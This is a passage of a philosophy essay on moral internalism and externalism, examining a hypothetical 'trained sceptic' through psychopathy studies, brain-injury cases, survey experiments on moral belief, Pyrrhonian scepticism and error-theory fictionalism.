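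A trained sceptic might have verdict competence and be completely unmoved by her verdicts. An unconditional internalist has to conclude that she isn't making moral judgements, however good her verdicts are. An externalist may grant that she has moral beliefs but say she lacks the desire that would make them matter to her. They disagree about what she believes, but neither can infer from her correct verdicts that she shares our values.

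A person's moral verdicts may reveal little about what motivates her. Bromwich describes Richard Joyce's example of Eugenie, a character of the Marquis de Sade's who is well brought up and has a fine moral sense until some libertines corrupt her. Afterwards she still calls charity good and licentiousness wicked, but she is now repelled by what she calls good and attracted to what she calls wicked. Bromwich doubts that a person could want evil for its own sake. But if Eugenie is possible, someone who heard only her verdicts would never notice that she had changed.

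The training argument faces this difficulty too, even though premise 3 is meant to take us from trained perception to belief. The argument has to use "moral belief" in the same sense in premises 3 and 4, and each available sense makes one of them harder to defend. If nobody counts as having a moral belief unless it moves her, premise 4 is secure, but we can't establish premise 3 without first finding out whether everyone who sees cases in the trained way is moved. If people can have moral beliefs just by drawing the right conclusions for the right reasons, premise 3 is easier to accept, but premise 4 is open to Patrick's counterexample.

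On one reading of unconditional internalism that Strandberg mentions, we don't call a judgement moral unless the person has the matching motivation. Similarly, a woman can't be a grandmother unless one of her children has had a child, but nothing in her own make-up ensures that this has happened. On this view, the sceptic and her neighbour could hold exactly the same belief about the father's story, and only the neighbour's would count as a moral judgement. Saying that the sceptic makes no moral judgements would then tell us only that she is unmoved, which we already knew.

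We can infer motive from competence only if full competence includes being motivated. This is somewhat plausible, because full competence involves responding emotionally as members of the practice do, and being indignant at the father partly involves wanting him to stop. But not all emotions bring a motive to act. People in a theatre can be indignant at Iago without any inclination to climb on to the stage. So the claim needs a defence based on what moral emotions are like. If that defence succeeded, the motive would come with the emotion whether or not the sceptic had any moral beliefs, and premise 4 would be unnecessary. Even then, she might want the father to stop only because his story makes her wince, not because she cares about the boy. We also couldn't tell from her verdicts alone that she was fully competent.

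On Smith's version of the conditional thesis, an unmoved person may still be making genuine moral judgements, provided that she is practically irrational. So we can predict a motive from a correct verdict only if we know that the verdict expresses a judgement and that the speaker is rational in the relevant way. If the trained sceptic has no moral beliefs, she can be unmoved and perfectly rational, because the wide-scope requirement forbids only having the belief without the desire. The same is true of an error theorist who accepts Smith's analysis. She would think that fully rational people wouldn't all want the same things, so she wouldn't believe that any act was right, and her indifference wouldn't conflict with any of her beliefs.

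If the condition is normal psychology, we need to know that the speaker is normal in the ways that matter. We can reasonably assume this about most people, and so can an externalist, since he agrees that most people want to do what is right. But we can't assume it about someone who claims that her training gave her our verdicts without any of our moral beliefs.

We cannot conclude anything about an individual from community internalism. The sceptic lives among people who are generally moved by their moral judgements, so she could have moral beliefs whose content she borrows from them, without caring about any of those beliefs. But the thesis does rule out a whole community of people like her. If everybody's verdicts were like hers, and nobody had ever been moved by cruelty, we could no longer say that they were talking about right and wrong.

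## Evidence from psychopathy, brain injury and surveys

Patrick and the scientists of Amorality are inventions, so each side can describe them to suit its own theory. Psychologists have studied real people who seem to know right from wrong but not to care. Most of this research is about psychopathy, a group of personality traits that includes superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control and a lack of empathy and guilt. Philosophers also discuss patients with injuries to the front of the brain who could still say what a sensible person would do, but whose lives fell apart after the injury.

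The two groups bear on different premises of the training argument. People with psychopathy have often been callous since childhood. If they give the same verdicts as everyone else, they probably didn't learn to do so by training feelings like ours, and premise 1 is doubtful. The brain-injured patients had an ordinary upbringing and lost something as adults, like the chef who lost her sense of smell. If they still hold their old moral beliefs but those beliefs no longer move them at all, premise 4 is false. Neither group quite matches the trained sceptic, because they don't typically say that they have no moral beliefs.

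### The moral/conventional task

A four-year-old knows that she mustn't talk in class and mustn't pull another child's hair. She will probably say that talking would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but she won't say the same about pulling hair. Psychologists call the rule about talking conventional and the rule about hair-pulling moral. The moral/conventional task tests whether people can tell such rules apart, and according to *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three can do so reliably.

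James Blair gave the task to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients, and published the results in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995). *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes the psychopathic patients as psychiatric hospital patients legally classed as having Psychopathic Disorder. These patients treated talking in class like hitting someone, and tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. Blair had expected them to treat both as wrong only because of a rule.

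One explanation is that the psychopaths lack empathy. They don't feel for the victim, so they don't see his suffering as a reason not to hit him even if the teacher allows it. To them, both acts merely break rules. This explains why they would treat the acts alike, but not why they would call both inexcusable. Blair suggested that they wanted to show how much they respected rules, as a patient who hopes for release might. But a patient with that motive could also see the difference and hide it.

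In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the incentive to look good. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that other people had rated half of the acts as wrong even if no rule or law forbade them, and asked them which half. Someone who called every act wrong in this sense would get only half the answers right, so the prisoners had nothing to gain by being strict. A prisoner's total psychopathy score didn't predict how well he did, though his IQ and some of the separate traits that make up psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic offenders can't know what is morally wrong.

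This doesn't quite contradict Blair, because Blair asked patients what *they* thought about hitting and talking, while the prisoners had to work out what other people had thought. The trained sceptic could answer the prisoners' question honestly without believing that anything is wrong. The prisoners' success is therefore fairly good evidence of verdict competence in simple cases, but it isn't evidence either way about whether they had moral beliefs. Neither study measured whether anyone was moved.

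The evidence from the original task has another weakness. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, point out that the adult psychopaths judged stories written for children, and that they called most acts forbidden, while juveniles with psychopathic traits called most of them permissible. If a lack of empathy causes both mistakes, we need an explanation of why it has opposite effects in juveniles and adults.

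### Psychopathic offenders and moral dilemmas

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people would divert it, but far fewer would push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, though this too would kill one person and save five. Psychologists call the footbridge a personal dilemma, because it involves direct physical harm, and the side track an impersonal one. Some think we refuse to push the man because the idea horrifies us. If so, people with blunted emotions should be more willing to push him.

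Cima and her colleagues studied 14 psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands, 23 other offenders from the same forensic hospital and 35 men with no convictions. Each man answered yes or no to seven impersonal and 14 personal moral dilemmas. In one personal dilemma, people are hiding from enemy soldiers, and a crying baby will give them all away unless somebody kills it. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more readily than personal harm, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. The researchers concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong as well as anyone but don't care.

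These dilemmas test verdict competence better than the stories about school do, since parents seldom teach their children how to judge such cases. But the study was small, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference. In eight of the eleven dilemmas where the harm would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders accepted it more often on average than the comparison groups did, and in four of these the gap was between 20 and 40 percentage points. It is also unclear how psychopathic the offenders were. The researchers used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, on which clinicians give a score of up to 40 after interviewing the person and studying their records, and counted anyone who scored at least 26 as a psychopath. They report a mean of 27.08 and a standard deviation of 8.61 for this group, but scores that all lie between 26 and 40 can't have both that mean and that standard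 deviation.

The wording also matters, because each dilemma was followed by the question "Would you do it?", with the particular act filled in. A man may say that he would kill the baby and also think it would be wrong, so his answer needn't be a moral verdict. The researchers did ask more directly about familiar duties, such as how important it is to keep a promise to a friend or not to steal, and again found no significant difference. They intended these questions as a check on lying, but a man who wants to make a good impression can easily say that promises are very important.

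The researchers didn't measure whether the psychopathic offenders cared about any of the verdicts. As evidence that they didn't care, the researchers relied on the men's crimes and diagnoses, and on a stress test in which the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders. A man's crimes don't show that he had no motive to refrain from them, since he may, like Bromwich's bully, have felt some reluctance that other motives outweighed. And someone whose cortisol doesn't rise in a stress test might still be a little inclined to keep his promises.

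### Larger samples

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 27 samples totalling 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas like the trolley problem. Others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which score people on their reasons rather than their verdicts. In Kohlberg's best-known story, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his dying wife. Someone who mentions only the risk of prison gets a low score, and someone who appeals to the value of human life gets a high one, whichever choice they recommend.

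People with more psychopathic traits gave somewhat more unusual answers. The overall correlation was 0.14 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), so psychopathy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in moral judgement. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for moral reasoning, and the figure for reasoning could easily be due to chance. Results varied widely between studies. The average correlation was 0.18 in published studies but only 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that even the small overall figure may be too high.

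This is strong evidence against the popular idea that psychopaths have no grasp of morality. It is weaker evidence that they judge just as we do, partly because the tests are crude. *An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) tested 191 undergraduates and found no consistent link between psychopathic traits and answers to dilemmas. But the students' answers to one personal dilemma only weakly predicted their answers to the next, so a total score over ten of them was a poor measure of any stable tendency. A poor measure makes a real relationship look smaller than it is. These students were also among the 4,376 participants in the larger analysis, so their results don't confirm it independently.

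Another fault of the dilemmas is that people can give the same answer for very different reasons. A conscientious utilitarian might push the man off the footbridge because she thinks five lives matter more than one, while someone else might do it because killing doesn't much bother him. The usual scoring treats them the same. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews research with a newer method, which varies both the consequences of an act and the moral norms that apply to it, so that researchers can tell how far each affects a person's answers.

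In one study in that review, researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others whether society would. If people high in psychopathy give unusual answers only because they are wrong about what society accepts, their answers should be equally unusual whichever question they get. If they know what society accepts but have different standards, only their personal answers should be unusual. The results suggested that they are a little worse at predicting our verdicts, and that they also disagree with some of the verdicts they predict correctly. The trained sceptic would answer the question about society perfectly, but it isn't clear how she would answer the personal one.

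Researchers still disagree about whether psychopathy involves any deficit in moral judgement. Larsen and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2020 and found "no consistent, well-replicated evidence" of one. A reply reproduced in Ethical Psychology (2022) objects that the only dilemma studies they included used the traditional scoring, and that the newer method shows substantial differences, particularly in how far people follow moral norms. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) offers a different explanation of the mixed findings. In that study, some components of psychopathy predicted opposite answers to the same kind of dilemma, so a total score could conceal both effects.

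The choice of cases may matter even more. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (2015) argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. In that study, people with more psychopathic traits judged differently when asked whether it is acceptable to cause someone emotional distress. If this is right, someone who gives the usual answer about the footbridge may still misjudge the father's bed-wetting story, where no one dies and what matters is the boy's embarrassment.

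Marshall and her colleagues also pooled nine samples in which people reported which considerations matter to their moral judgements. People with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether anyone was harmed, with a correlation of −0.26, but hardly less to loyalty. These results are more relevant to premise 2 than verdicts are, because they concern what people count as a reason, but they rely on self-reports. Together with the small differences in verdicts, they suggest that a person can come to judge much as we do while caring less than we do about the victims.

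This counts against premise 1, but not decisively. Most of the participants had some feeling for others, and many were students with only slightly more psychopathic traits than their friends. Even severe psychopaths may have enough feeling to learn from. There is also some evidence that verdicts and feelings diverge only gradually. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?*, an article by researchers for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders with strong psychopathic traits show a wider range of unusual moral reasoning than adults do. The researchers suggest that moral reasoning may mature with age, or that adults may be better at giving socially desirable answers. Someone who has learned to give such answers reliably, without agreeing with them, is close to being a trained sceptic.

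### A patient who knew what to do

Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a man known as EVR in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge in a Patient with Acquired Sociopathy* (1991). When he was 35, surgeons removed a tumour from the front of his brain, and he was left with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that helps connect decisions with emotions. Before this he had done well at work and had a family. Afterwards he lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, and divorced twice. His intelligence was still well above average.

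In the laboratory, Saver and Damasio asked him to think of ways out of an awkward social situation, predict what would happen next, plan the steps towards a goal, and discuss moral dilemmas such as Heinz's. He did as well as healthy people or better. So his troubles did not come from forgetting how people ought to behave, or from being unable to work it out when asked.

Adina Roskies used patients like EVR to argue against internalism in *Are Ethical Judgments Intrinsically Motivational?* (2003). She argued that these patients make moral judgements but aren't motivated by them. They learned moral language in the ordinary way, still use it correctly and reason normally, so it would be arbitrary to say that the injury removed only their moral beliefs. As evidence that the judgements don't motivate them, she cited their behaviour and measurements of skin conductance, which rises when people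 sweat slightly. Disturbing pictures raise it in most people, but didn't in these patients. Roskies thought that an internalist could answer this argument only by weakening the thesis until it had almost no content, which was also Lillehammer's complaint about the conditional versions.

In *Internalism and the Evidence from Psychopaths and "Acquired Sociopaths"* (2008), Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that internalism is about what a person judges that she herself ought to do, here and now. EVR's good answers were mostly about what somebody should do in an imaginary situation, and we don't know what he judged when he was about to sign the contract that ruined him. They also denied that skin conductance measures motivation. Someone may donate to a famine charity every month without sweating, or sweat at a picture of a car crash without being inclined to do anything.

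Both objections are convincing. EVR's failures also don't look like a lack of specifically moral motivation. He damaged his own prospects at least as much as anyone else's, and he presumably wanted to stay solvent. He seems to have had trouble making decisions and carrying them out, whatever they were about. Smith could therefore say that EVR is practically irrational, as a depressed person may be, and so isn't a counterexample to an internalism that is conditional on rationality. An unconditional internalist could say that EVR had some motivation to keep his commitments, but not enough to make him keep them.

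Roskies has a stronger case about belief. Suppose a man has thought for thirty years that people ought to keep their promises. After an operation he starts breaking his, but he still says that people ought to keep them and can still explain why. We need a good reason to deny that he believes it, and his broken promises aren't enough, since plenty of healthy people break promises they think they ought to keep. Kennett and Fine question only whether he applies this general belief to himself at the right moment.

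In this respect EVR may have been like the party guest who had only verdict competence about the friend in trouble. He gave excellent answers whenever a psychologist asked the question, but perhaps nothing prompted him to ask it himself. If so, he is good evidence that verdict competence can survive without full competence, but not that someone can see a case as calling for action and remain unmoved.

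Cima and her colleagues report that other patients with the same kind of injury agree with healthy people about impersonal dilemmas but are more willing to accept extremely unpleasant personal harms for a greater benefit. So it seems that people can answer most moral questions with blunted emotions, though not quite all. But Cima's psychopathic offenders also had blunted emotions and showed no significant difference on these dilemmas, so we can't yet say which emotions matter.

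The age at which someone is injured may matter a great deal. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. Their lives went badly, as EVR's did, but they also did poorly on tests of social and moral reasoning, which he had not. One natural explanation is that people need emotional responses to learn moral judgement but not to continue using it, just as someone who has gone deaf may still be able to write music. This would support premise 1, but it would also help a sceptic whose parents brought her up to judge as they do, because she could lose her moral responses and keep much of her skill. However, there were only two patients, and such early damage may have made it harder for them to learn from praise and punishment of any kind.

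### Understanding and believing that an act is wrong

Philosophers often support their view of the amoralist by appealing to what we would ordinarily say about such a person. In 2002, Shaun Nichols asked people about John, a murderous psychopath who says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85 per cent said that John really understood that it was wrong, which seems to support externalism.

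Gunnar Björnsson and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 with a milder case and different wording. Anna is choosing between two phones that are alike except that buying one sends $20 to relieve starvation in Sudan, at no cost to her. She classes buying the other phone as "morally wrong", but this has no influence on her choice. 76 per cent of participants said that Anna *understands* that it is wrong not to choose the phone with the donation. Among other participants, only 46 per cent agreed that she *believes* it, and 49 per cent agreed that she herself *thinks* it.

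In *Moral internalism, amoralist skepticism and the factivity effect*, Shields (2016) calls this the factivity effect. A verb is factive if it implies that what follows is true. Saying that Anna understands that her choice is wrong implies that it is wrong, whereas saying that she believes it leaves this open. Shields noticed that externalists tend to use factive verbs when they describe amoralists. Svavarsdóttir wrote that Patrick *knew* what was right and could not have cared less, and Brink's amoralist *recognises* moral considerations. Internalists are more likely to write about what a person believes or judges.

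This result is surprising because most philosophers think that knowing something involves believing it. Shields therefore tested several ways of explaining it away. One was that people say Anna understands because they take her to be using "wrong" in inverted commas, for what others call wrong. Some participants read about Jane, who agrees with a friend that it would be wrong to have an abortion merely to avoid parenthood, says that she doesn't care at all about doing what is wrong, and has the abortion. Others read about someone who smoked marijuana. The characters acknowledge that there is no consensus about these acts, so "wrong" can't simply mean what everyone calls wrong. Shields counted only the 77 of 400 participants who themselves thought the act was wrong. They were still much more willing to say that the character understood that it was wrong than that the character believed it.

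Jane could still be using moral words in a more sophisticated borrowed sense. As Lenman suggested about Patrick, she might mean that our moral code, consistently applied, forbids what she is doing. Shields considers a similar suggestion and thinks it unlikely that participants reasoned so elaborately. That seems right about the participants, but it doesn't tell us what somebody like Jane would mean.

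In his second study, Shields tested whether people deny that Jane believes something merely because she isn't thinking about it. An earlier experiment had found that people say a nervous student knows when Queen Elizabeth died but doesn't believe it. Other researchers had found that this effect disappears if people are first reminded that we still have beliefs when we are asleep. So Shields told 307 participants a story in which Jane bought $150 headphones for $15 because of a mistake at the till. Jane agreed with her friend Sandy that this was wrong, but said she didn't care. Sandy then took a nap. Participants agreed that the sleeping Sandy both understood and believed that it was wrong. They said that Jane understood it, but still denied that she believed it.

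The effect doesn't depend on particular verbs either. Shields asked another 93 people to rate similar statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 6.0 for "Jane knows that she shouldn't buy the headphones" and 2.7 for the same statement with "thinks" in place of "knows".

Shields suspects that people associate moral belief, but not moral knowledge, with feelings such as guilt. To test this, he told some of 139 participants that Jane believed it was wrong to pay the lower price and others that she understood it was wrong, and asked whether she felt guilty afterwards. Other participants read about Chris, who kept a $20 bill he had just seen someone drop. People who had read that the character believed the act was wrong were slightly more likely to say that he or she felt bad. But the choice of verb accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in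 these answers, compared with about 24 per cent in what people said about Jane in the second study, so guilt is probably only part of the explanation.

It is also unclear what participants meant by "believes". In the first study, Shields asked them whether the story *stated* that the character understood or believed that the act was wrong. The story stated only that she said so, but just nine participants answered correctly. Many must therefore have accepted that the story said she believed it, and then denied that she did. Shields suspected that the question was ambiguous and ignored the answers to it. Alternatively, people may use "believes" both for agreeing with something and for taking it to heart, and switch between the two.

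Whatever the explanation, these surveys are about how people use words, so they can't show whether anybody like Jane exists or what state of mind she would be in. They do make it harder for either side to claim the support of ordinary usage. Almost half of Björnsson's participants said that Anna believed her choice was wrong, so not everyone seems to regard a moral belief without any motivation as a contradiction in terms. This fits Smith's later suspicion that people's moral concepts are more diverse than he once thought.

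A sceptic with verdict competence and no moral feelings might seem to fit the majority's description of someone who understands that cruelty is wrong but doesn't believe it. She can't accept that description herself without admitting that cruelty is wrong. The fully competent sceptic is Jane's opposite. Jane says that she agrees but has no feelings to match, whereas the sceptic is indignant at the father's story but says that she doesn't believe it was cruel. None of these surveys asked about anyone like her, but if people judge belief by feeling, they may well decide that she has moral beliefs, whatever she says.

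### Does the evidence beg the question?

Suppose psychologists found a man whose moral verdicts were always right but never moved him. Internalists and externalists would disagree about him just as they disagree about an unmoved sceptic. Each side would use its own theory to classify him, and more experiments of the same kind wouldn't help. This is a serious objection to expecting Cima's offenders or EVR to settle the dispute by themselves.

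Victor Kumar answers it in *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016). He proposes that we treat moral judgement as a natural kind, a category that we discover by investigation, like a disease. Doctors could identify cases of malaria by their typical symptoms before anyone knew about the parasite. Similarly, we can start from the judgements that everybody accepts as moral and find out which features regularly occur together in them, without deciding in advance whether motivation is one of these features.

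Kumar takes his criterion from research on the moral/conventional task. People typically treat moral rules as more serious than conventional ones, as applying in other places and times, and as binding whatever the authorities say. By Kumar's criterion, someone who treats a rule this way is making a moral judgement about it, whether or not the judgement motivates him. Kumar thinks that psychopaths' capacity for this kind of judgement is impaired but not absent, so they are not clear counterexamples to internalism. But he also thinks that internalism has trouble explaining their moral deficits. A lack of empathy like the one Blair proposed might explain these deficits by damaging both judgement and motivation, even if the two have no necessary connection.

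This is a good answer to the charge of begging the question, because a criterion that doesn't mention motivation could have favoured either side. An internalist may object that the criterion leaves out the most important feature of moral judgement. But to show that, he would have to find that judgements with the other features normally lack something when the motivation is missing, which people can investigate. Even if motivation did belong to the group of features, it might not be necessary, just as a patient can have malaria without a fever.

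Kumar's conclusion about psychopaths is less secure than his method. It depends on how well psychopaths draw the moral/conventional distinction, and therefore on whether we trust Blair's results or those of Aharoni and his colleagues. The forced-choice version of the test can't settle this, because it tests whether prisoners know which rules other people treat as moral, and Kumar needs to know how the prisoners themselves treat those rules.

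This difficulty is acute with the trained sceptic, who would get every answer right on either version of the task. She would say that pulling hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it, that it is worse than talking in class, and that it would be just as wrong in another country. If treating a rule as moral only means giving these answers, she makes moral judgements by Kumar's criterion. If it means accepting the rule, we first have to find out whether she accepts it, and we can't do that from her answers.

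## Judging without believing

The trained sceptic can pass every version of the moral/conventional task, and she says that she accepts none of the rules in it. But she may still hold the moral beliefs she claims to lack. Some ancient sceptics claimed to live their daily lives without belief, and their critics raised a similar objection.

### Living by appearances

Sextus Empiricus was a doctor who probably lived in the second or third century AD. He belonged to the Pyrrhonists, a school of sceptics named after Pyrrho. Modern sceptics tend to ask whether we can know anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus*, the Pyrrhonists asked whether it is rational to believe anything, and they practised finding an equally strong argument against every argument they met. When the arguments balanced, they suspended judgement, and to their surprise they felt calm.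 In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, Sextus compares them with the painter Apelles, who failed to paint the foam on a horse's mouth, flung his sponge at the picture, and produced the foam by accident.

Critics objected that a person with no beliefs couldn't do anything. Sextus answers that sceptics act on appearances. They grant that honey seems sweet to them, and leave open only whether it is sweet in its own nature. Four things guide them in daily life: their natural ability to perceive and think; hunger and thirst, which drive them to eat and drink; laws and customs, by which they treat piety as good and impiety as bad; and training in some craft, which gives them work to do. Sextus adds that he says this "undogmatically".

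A Pyrrhonist at the father's table would call the bed-wetting story cruel because it struck him that way and because people here talk like that. Sextus treats religion similarly in a later book of the *Outlines*, where he writes that sceptics follow ordinary life in saying that there are gods and in worshipping them, but hold no opinion on whether gods exist. In *Against the Ethicists* he considers a sceptic ordered by a tyrant to do something unspeakable. Critics had claimed that such a man could neither obey nor refuse without judging one course to be worse. Sextus replies that the sceptic will decide by the laws and customs he grew up with. A sceptic from a city that admired obedience might therefore obey, though a believer from the same city might too.

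Sextus is a less helpful model for full competence, because he expected scepticism to change how people feel. He thought that someone in pain suffers more if she also believes that pain is bad by nature, and that the sceptic escapes this additional suffering. For the same reason, he says, the sceptic neither pursues nor avoids anything eagerly. This attitude is attractive when the pain is one's own, but a guest who called the father's story cruel and was only mildly bothered by it would not be responding as the others at the table did.

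### Does the Pyrrhonist have beliefs?

Frede (1987), in *The Skeptic's Beliefs*, argues that Pyrrhonists believed many things. Sextus distinguishes two senses of the Greek word *dogma*. In the wide sense, people have a *dogma* whenever they go along with something, and a sceptic who feels hot won't deny that he is. In the narrow sense, a *dogma* is assent to one of the non-evident things that the sciences investigate, and sceptics have none of those. On Frede's reading, a sceptic believes that honey is sweet, just as other people do, but has no view on whether sweetness belongs to the true nature of things.

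Frede explains the difference with a glass of wine that tastes sweet to me. If someone points out that I have just eaten something sour, I will stop thinking that the wine is sweet. But if they tell me that there is no sweetness in reality, only chemical properties that make the wine taste as it does, I may accept this and still think that the wine is sweet.

A guest who thinks the father's story was cruel will probably drop the thought if she realises that it bothered her only because her own brother used to tease her. A philosopher may unsettle her in a similar way by persuading her that nothing has value in reality, but she may still go on thinking that the story was cruel and that somebody's toast to the grandmother was kind. If the trained sceptic is like the guest after the philosopher has persuaded her, the sceptic has moral beliefs, and her doubts are about metaethics.

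Frede's comparison doesn't cover every sceptic, though. Knowing the chemistry of wine doesn't stop us from correctly calling it sweet, because it still reliably tastes sweet. But an error theorist thinks the ordinary moral claim is itself mistaken, so she can't regard "the story was cruel" as true in an everyday sense unless she gives it a new meaning.

Frede may also be wrong about Sextus. *Doubt, Dogmatism, and the Dunamis Antithetikē*, an Oxford thesis, argues that Sextus contrasts how things appear only with how they are, whereas Frede needs a third category, how they *really* are. It adds that Sextus's methods of producing doubt can apply to any claim, so it is unclear why everyday beliefs should be safe from them. The thesis favours Jonathan Barnes's reading, on which how much a sceptic doubts depends on which questions happen to trouble her. If so, a Pyrrhonist who had never been troubled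 by questions of right and wrong could keep all her moral beliefs.

Myles Burnyeat read Sextus as recommending a life without beliefs, and argued in *Can the Sceptic Live His Scepticism?* (1980) that nobody could live it. According to the thesis, Burnyeat's sceptic keeps bodily drives and natural inclinations after suspending judgement, but loses emotions. Such a Pyrrhonist could have at most verdict competence. The thesis objects that Burnyeat turns the sceptic into a robot, who could hardly go on inquiring as Sextus says sceptics do.

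Burnyeat's main argument is about what "appears" means. An oar in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight, but the Pyrrhonist also says that the arguments on two sides of a question appear equally strong to him. Burnyeat thought that this second kind of appearance is just the Pyrrhonist's opinion that they *are* equally strong. Hauptli (2005) suggests replying that habits of thought force the sceptic to assent to such claims, much as his senses and desires constrain him elsewhere. *Skepticism Presentation to Phi Sigma Tau Panel* points out that Burnyeat could then ask whether this assent depends on some further belief, and so on.

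This argument is a problem for the trained sceptic when she has to think. Her wince at the father's story may be like the look of the oar. But she reached her verdict on the slow dentist by considering that he had mended the tooth well but slowed down whenever the patient gripped the chair. If Burnyeat is right, she can't find that the reasons count against the dentist and still have no opinion on whether he behaved badly.

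That goes too far, because people often follow reasons to a conclusion they don't accept. A judge may tell jurors to ignore a confession the police obtained illegally. A conscientious juror weighs the remaining evidence, finds that it doesn't prove the defendant's guilt, and votes to acquit him while believing he did it. Her vote expresses a real judgement about what follows from the evidence she is allowed to use. The sceptic can say that she judges the dentist in the same way, by working out what follows from concerns she doesn't share.

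*Skepticism and Everyday Life* (2011) raises the simpler objection that ordinary life is full of beliefs, so someone without them does not live as ordinary people do. Custom requires worshippers to believe in the god as well as bring the goat, and morality has similar customs. When the father apologises to his son, the boy will want to know whether he means it, and an apology from someone who doesn't think he did anything wrong is defective even if nobody finds out. The trained sceptic knows this rule and can tell when others break it, but she has to break it herself whenever she apologises, unless she has a moral belief after all.

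### Speaking from a point of view one doesn't share

The philosopher of law Joseph Raz wanted to explain how someone can say what people legally ought to do without accepting that they ought to do it. In *The Authority of Law* (1979), he imagines an Orthodox Jew who knows little about rabbinical law and asks a friend, a Catholic who is an expert on it, what he should do. The friend tells him, and both understand that the friend doesn't believe anyone is really bound by these rules. Raz calls an answer like this a detached statement.

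Raz denies that the expert who says "should" is talking about anybody's beliefs, though it may sound as if he is using the word in inverted commas, to mean what other people call obligatory. On some obscure point, the expert may reach a conclusion that no rabbi has ever considered, and he may be right. This account also fits the trained sceptic, who can tell everyone at a dinner party that they have misjudged the dentist.

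The expert's verdict is sincere, and he believes that rabbinical law requires this of his friend. But he doesn't believe that his friend simply ought to do it, and the verdict gives him no motive to do the same. So Raz's example shows that a person can give correct verdicts about what one ought to do, even in new cases, without holding the belief that such verdicts usually express.

But the expert can consult texts and earlier rulings, while the sceptic has no such help with the dentist and has to rely on how the case strikes her. The expert also eats what he likes at home. If he kept the dietary laws in private, felt ashamed after eating ham, and brought up his children to feel the same, we would begin to doubt that his statements were detached. A fully competent sceptic is more like this man than like Raz's expert, because she notices cases without being asked and cares about them.

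The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard went further than Raz's expert and lived by a system he thought was mistaken. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), he describes how the Azande of central Africa consulted a poison oracle. They agreed which answer a chicken's death would mean, then gave the chicken poison and put their question. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison and let the oracles decide his household's affairs, which he found as satisfactory as any other way he knew of running a home. He also wrote that witches, as the Azande understood them, could not exist.

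Evans-Pritchard was not sure that he had followed Azande practice without sharing the belief behind it. Many years later, he wrote that he had in some way accepted Azande ideas while living among them, and that a person who has to act as though he believes comes to half-believe. Yet he could tell what the oracle had decided by looking at the chicken, without relying on his feelings, and he eventually went home to a country where nobody consulted it. The trained sceptic has to use her feelings to reach moral verdicts, and there is no country where people don't make them. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that she may find it difficult to keep appearances and beliefs apart for a lifetime.

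### What an error theorist might do

An error theorist who stops believing moral claims has to decide what to do about moral talk. Isserow (2017), in *What to do when the world doesn’t play along*, calls this the "what next?" question and compares four answers. The error theorist can abolish moral talk, treat it as a fiction, carry on believing it in daily life, or revise it.

Abolitionists want to give up morality entirely. They argue, for instance, that moral convictions make quarrels worse and that people have misused morality throughout history. An abolitionist has no moral beliefs and stops giving verdicts. She may still visit her sick neighbour out of affection, or pay her taxes for fear of prison. If asked what morality forbids, she can give a detached answer. But she isn't a trained sceptic in the full sense, because she has left the practice.

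In *Ethics Without Errors*, Dines (2023) doubts that abolitionism fits with the error theory meant to justify it, and uses this difficulty to argue against the theory. He argues that if every moral claim were mistaken, taking an ethical point of view would be in some way illegitimate. But ethical thinking is indispensable in practice, he says, and not illegitimate, so he concludes that the theory is false. The sceptic can accept that we need the practice but will say that we can have it without the beliefs. Dines's argument gives her no reason to accept his claim that the ethical point of view is legitimate.

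Fictionalists try to show how a sceptic could judge without believing. In *The Myth of Morality* (2001), Richard Joyce proposed that an error theorist could make-believe that some acts are wrong. In everyday life she would say and think that stealing is wrong, and she would deny it only when thinking critically, as in a philosophy seminar. Joyce compares her to someone who tells himself he must do fifty sit-ups every day. He could stay fit if he missed the odd day, but he knows that skipping one day would make it easier to skip others. Similarly, the error theorist decides once to adopt the make-believe, and after that stealing doesn't even occur to her in a shop.

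The fictionalist keeps our everyday verdicts and replaces the beliefs with make-belief. Jonas Olson, another error theorist, doubts she can keep this up. If she becomes absorbed in the pretence, she may start to believe it. If she constantly reminds herself that it is a pretence, it will stop influencing what she does. Isserow thinks the first danger is exaggerated, because people feel and act differently when they make-believe than when they believe. In a study she cites, participants pretended that there was a burglar in the basement. One dialled the emergency number but made sure the call didn't go through.

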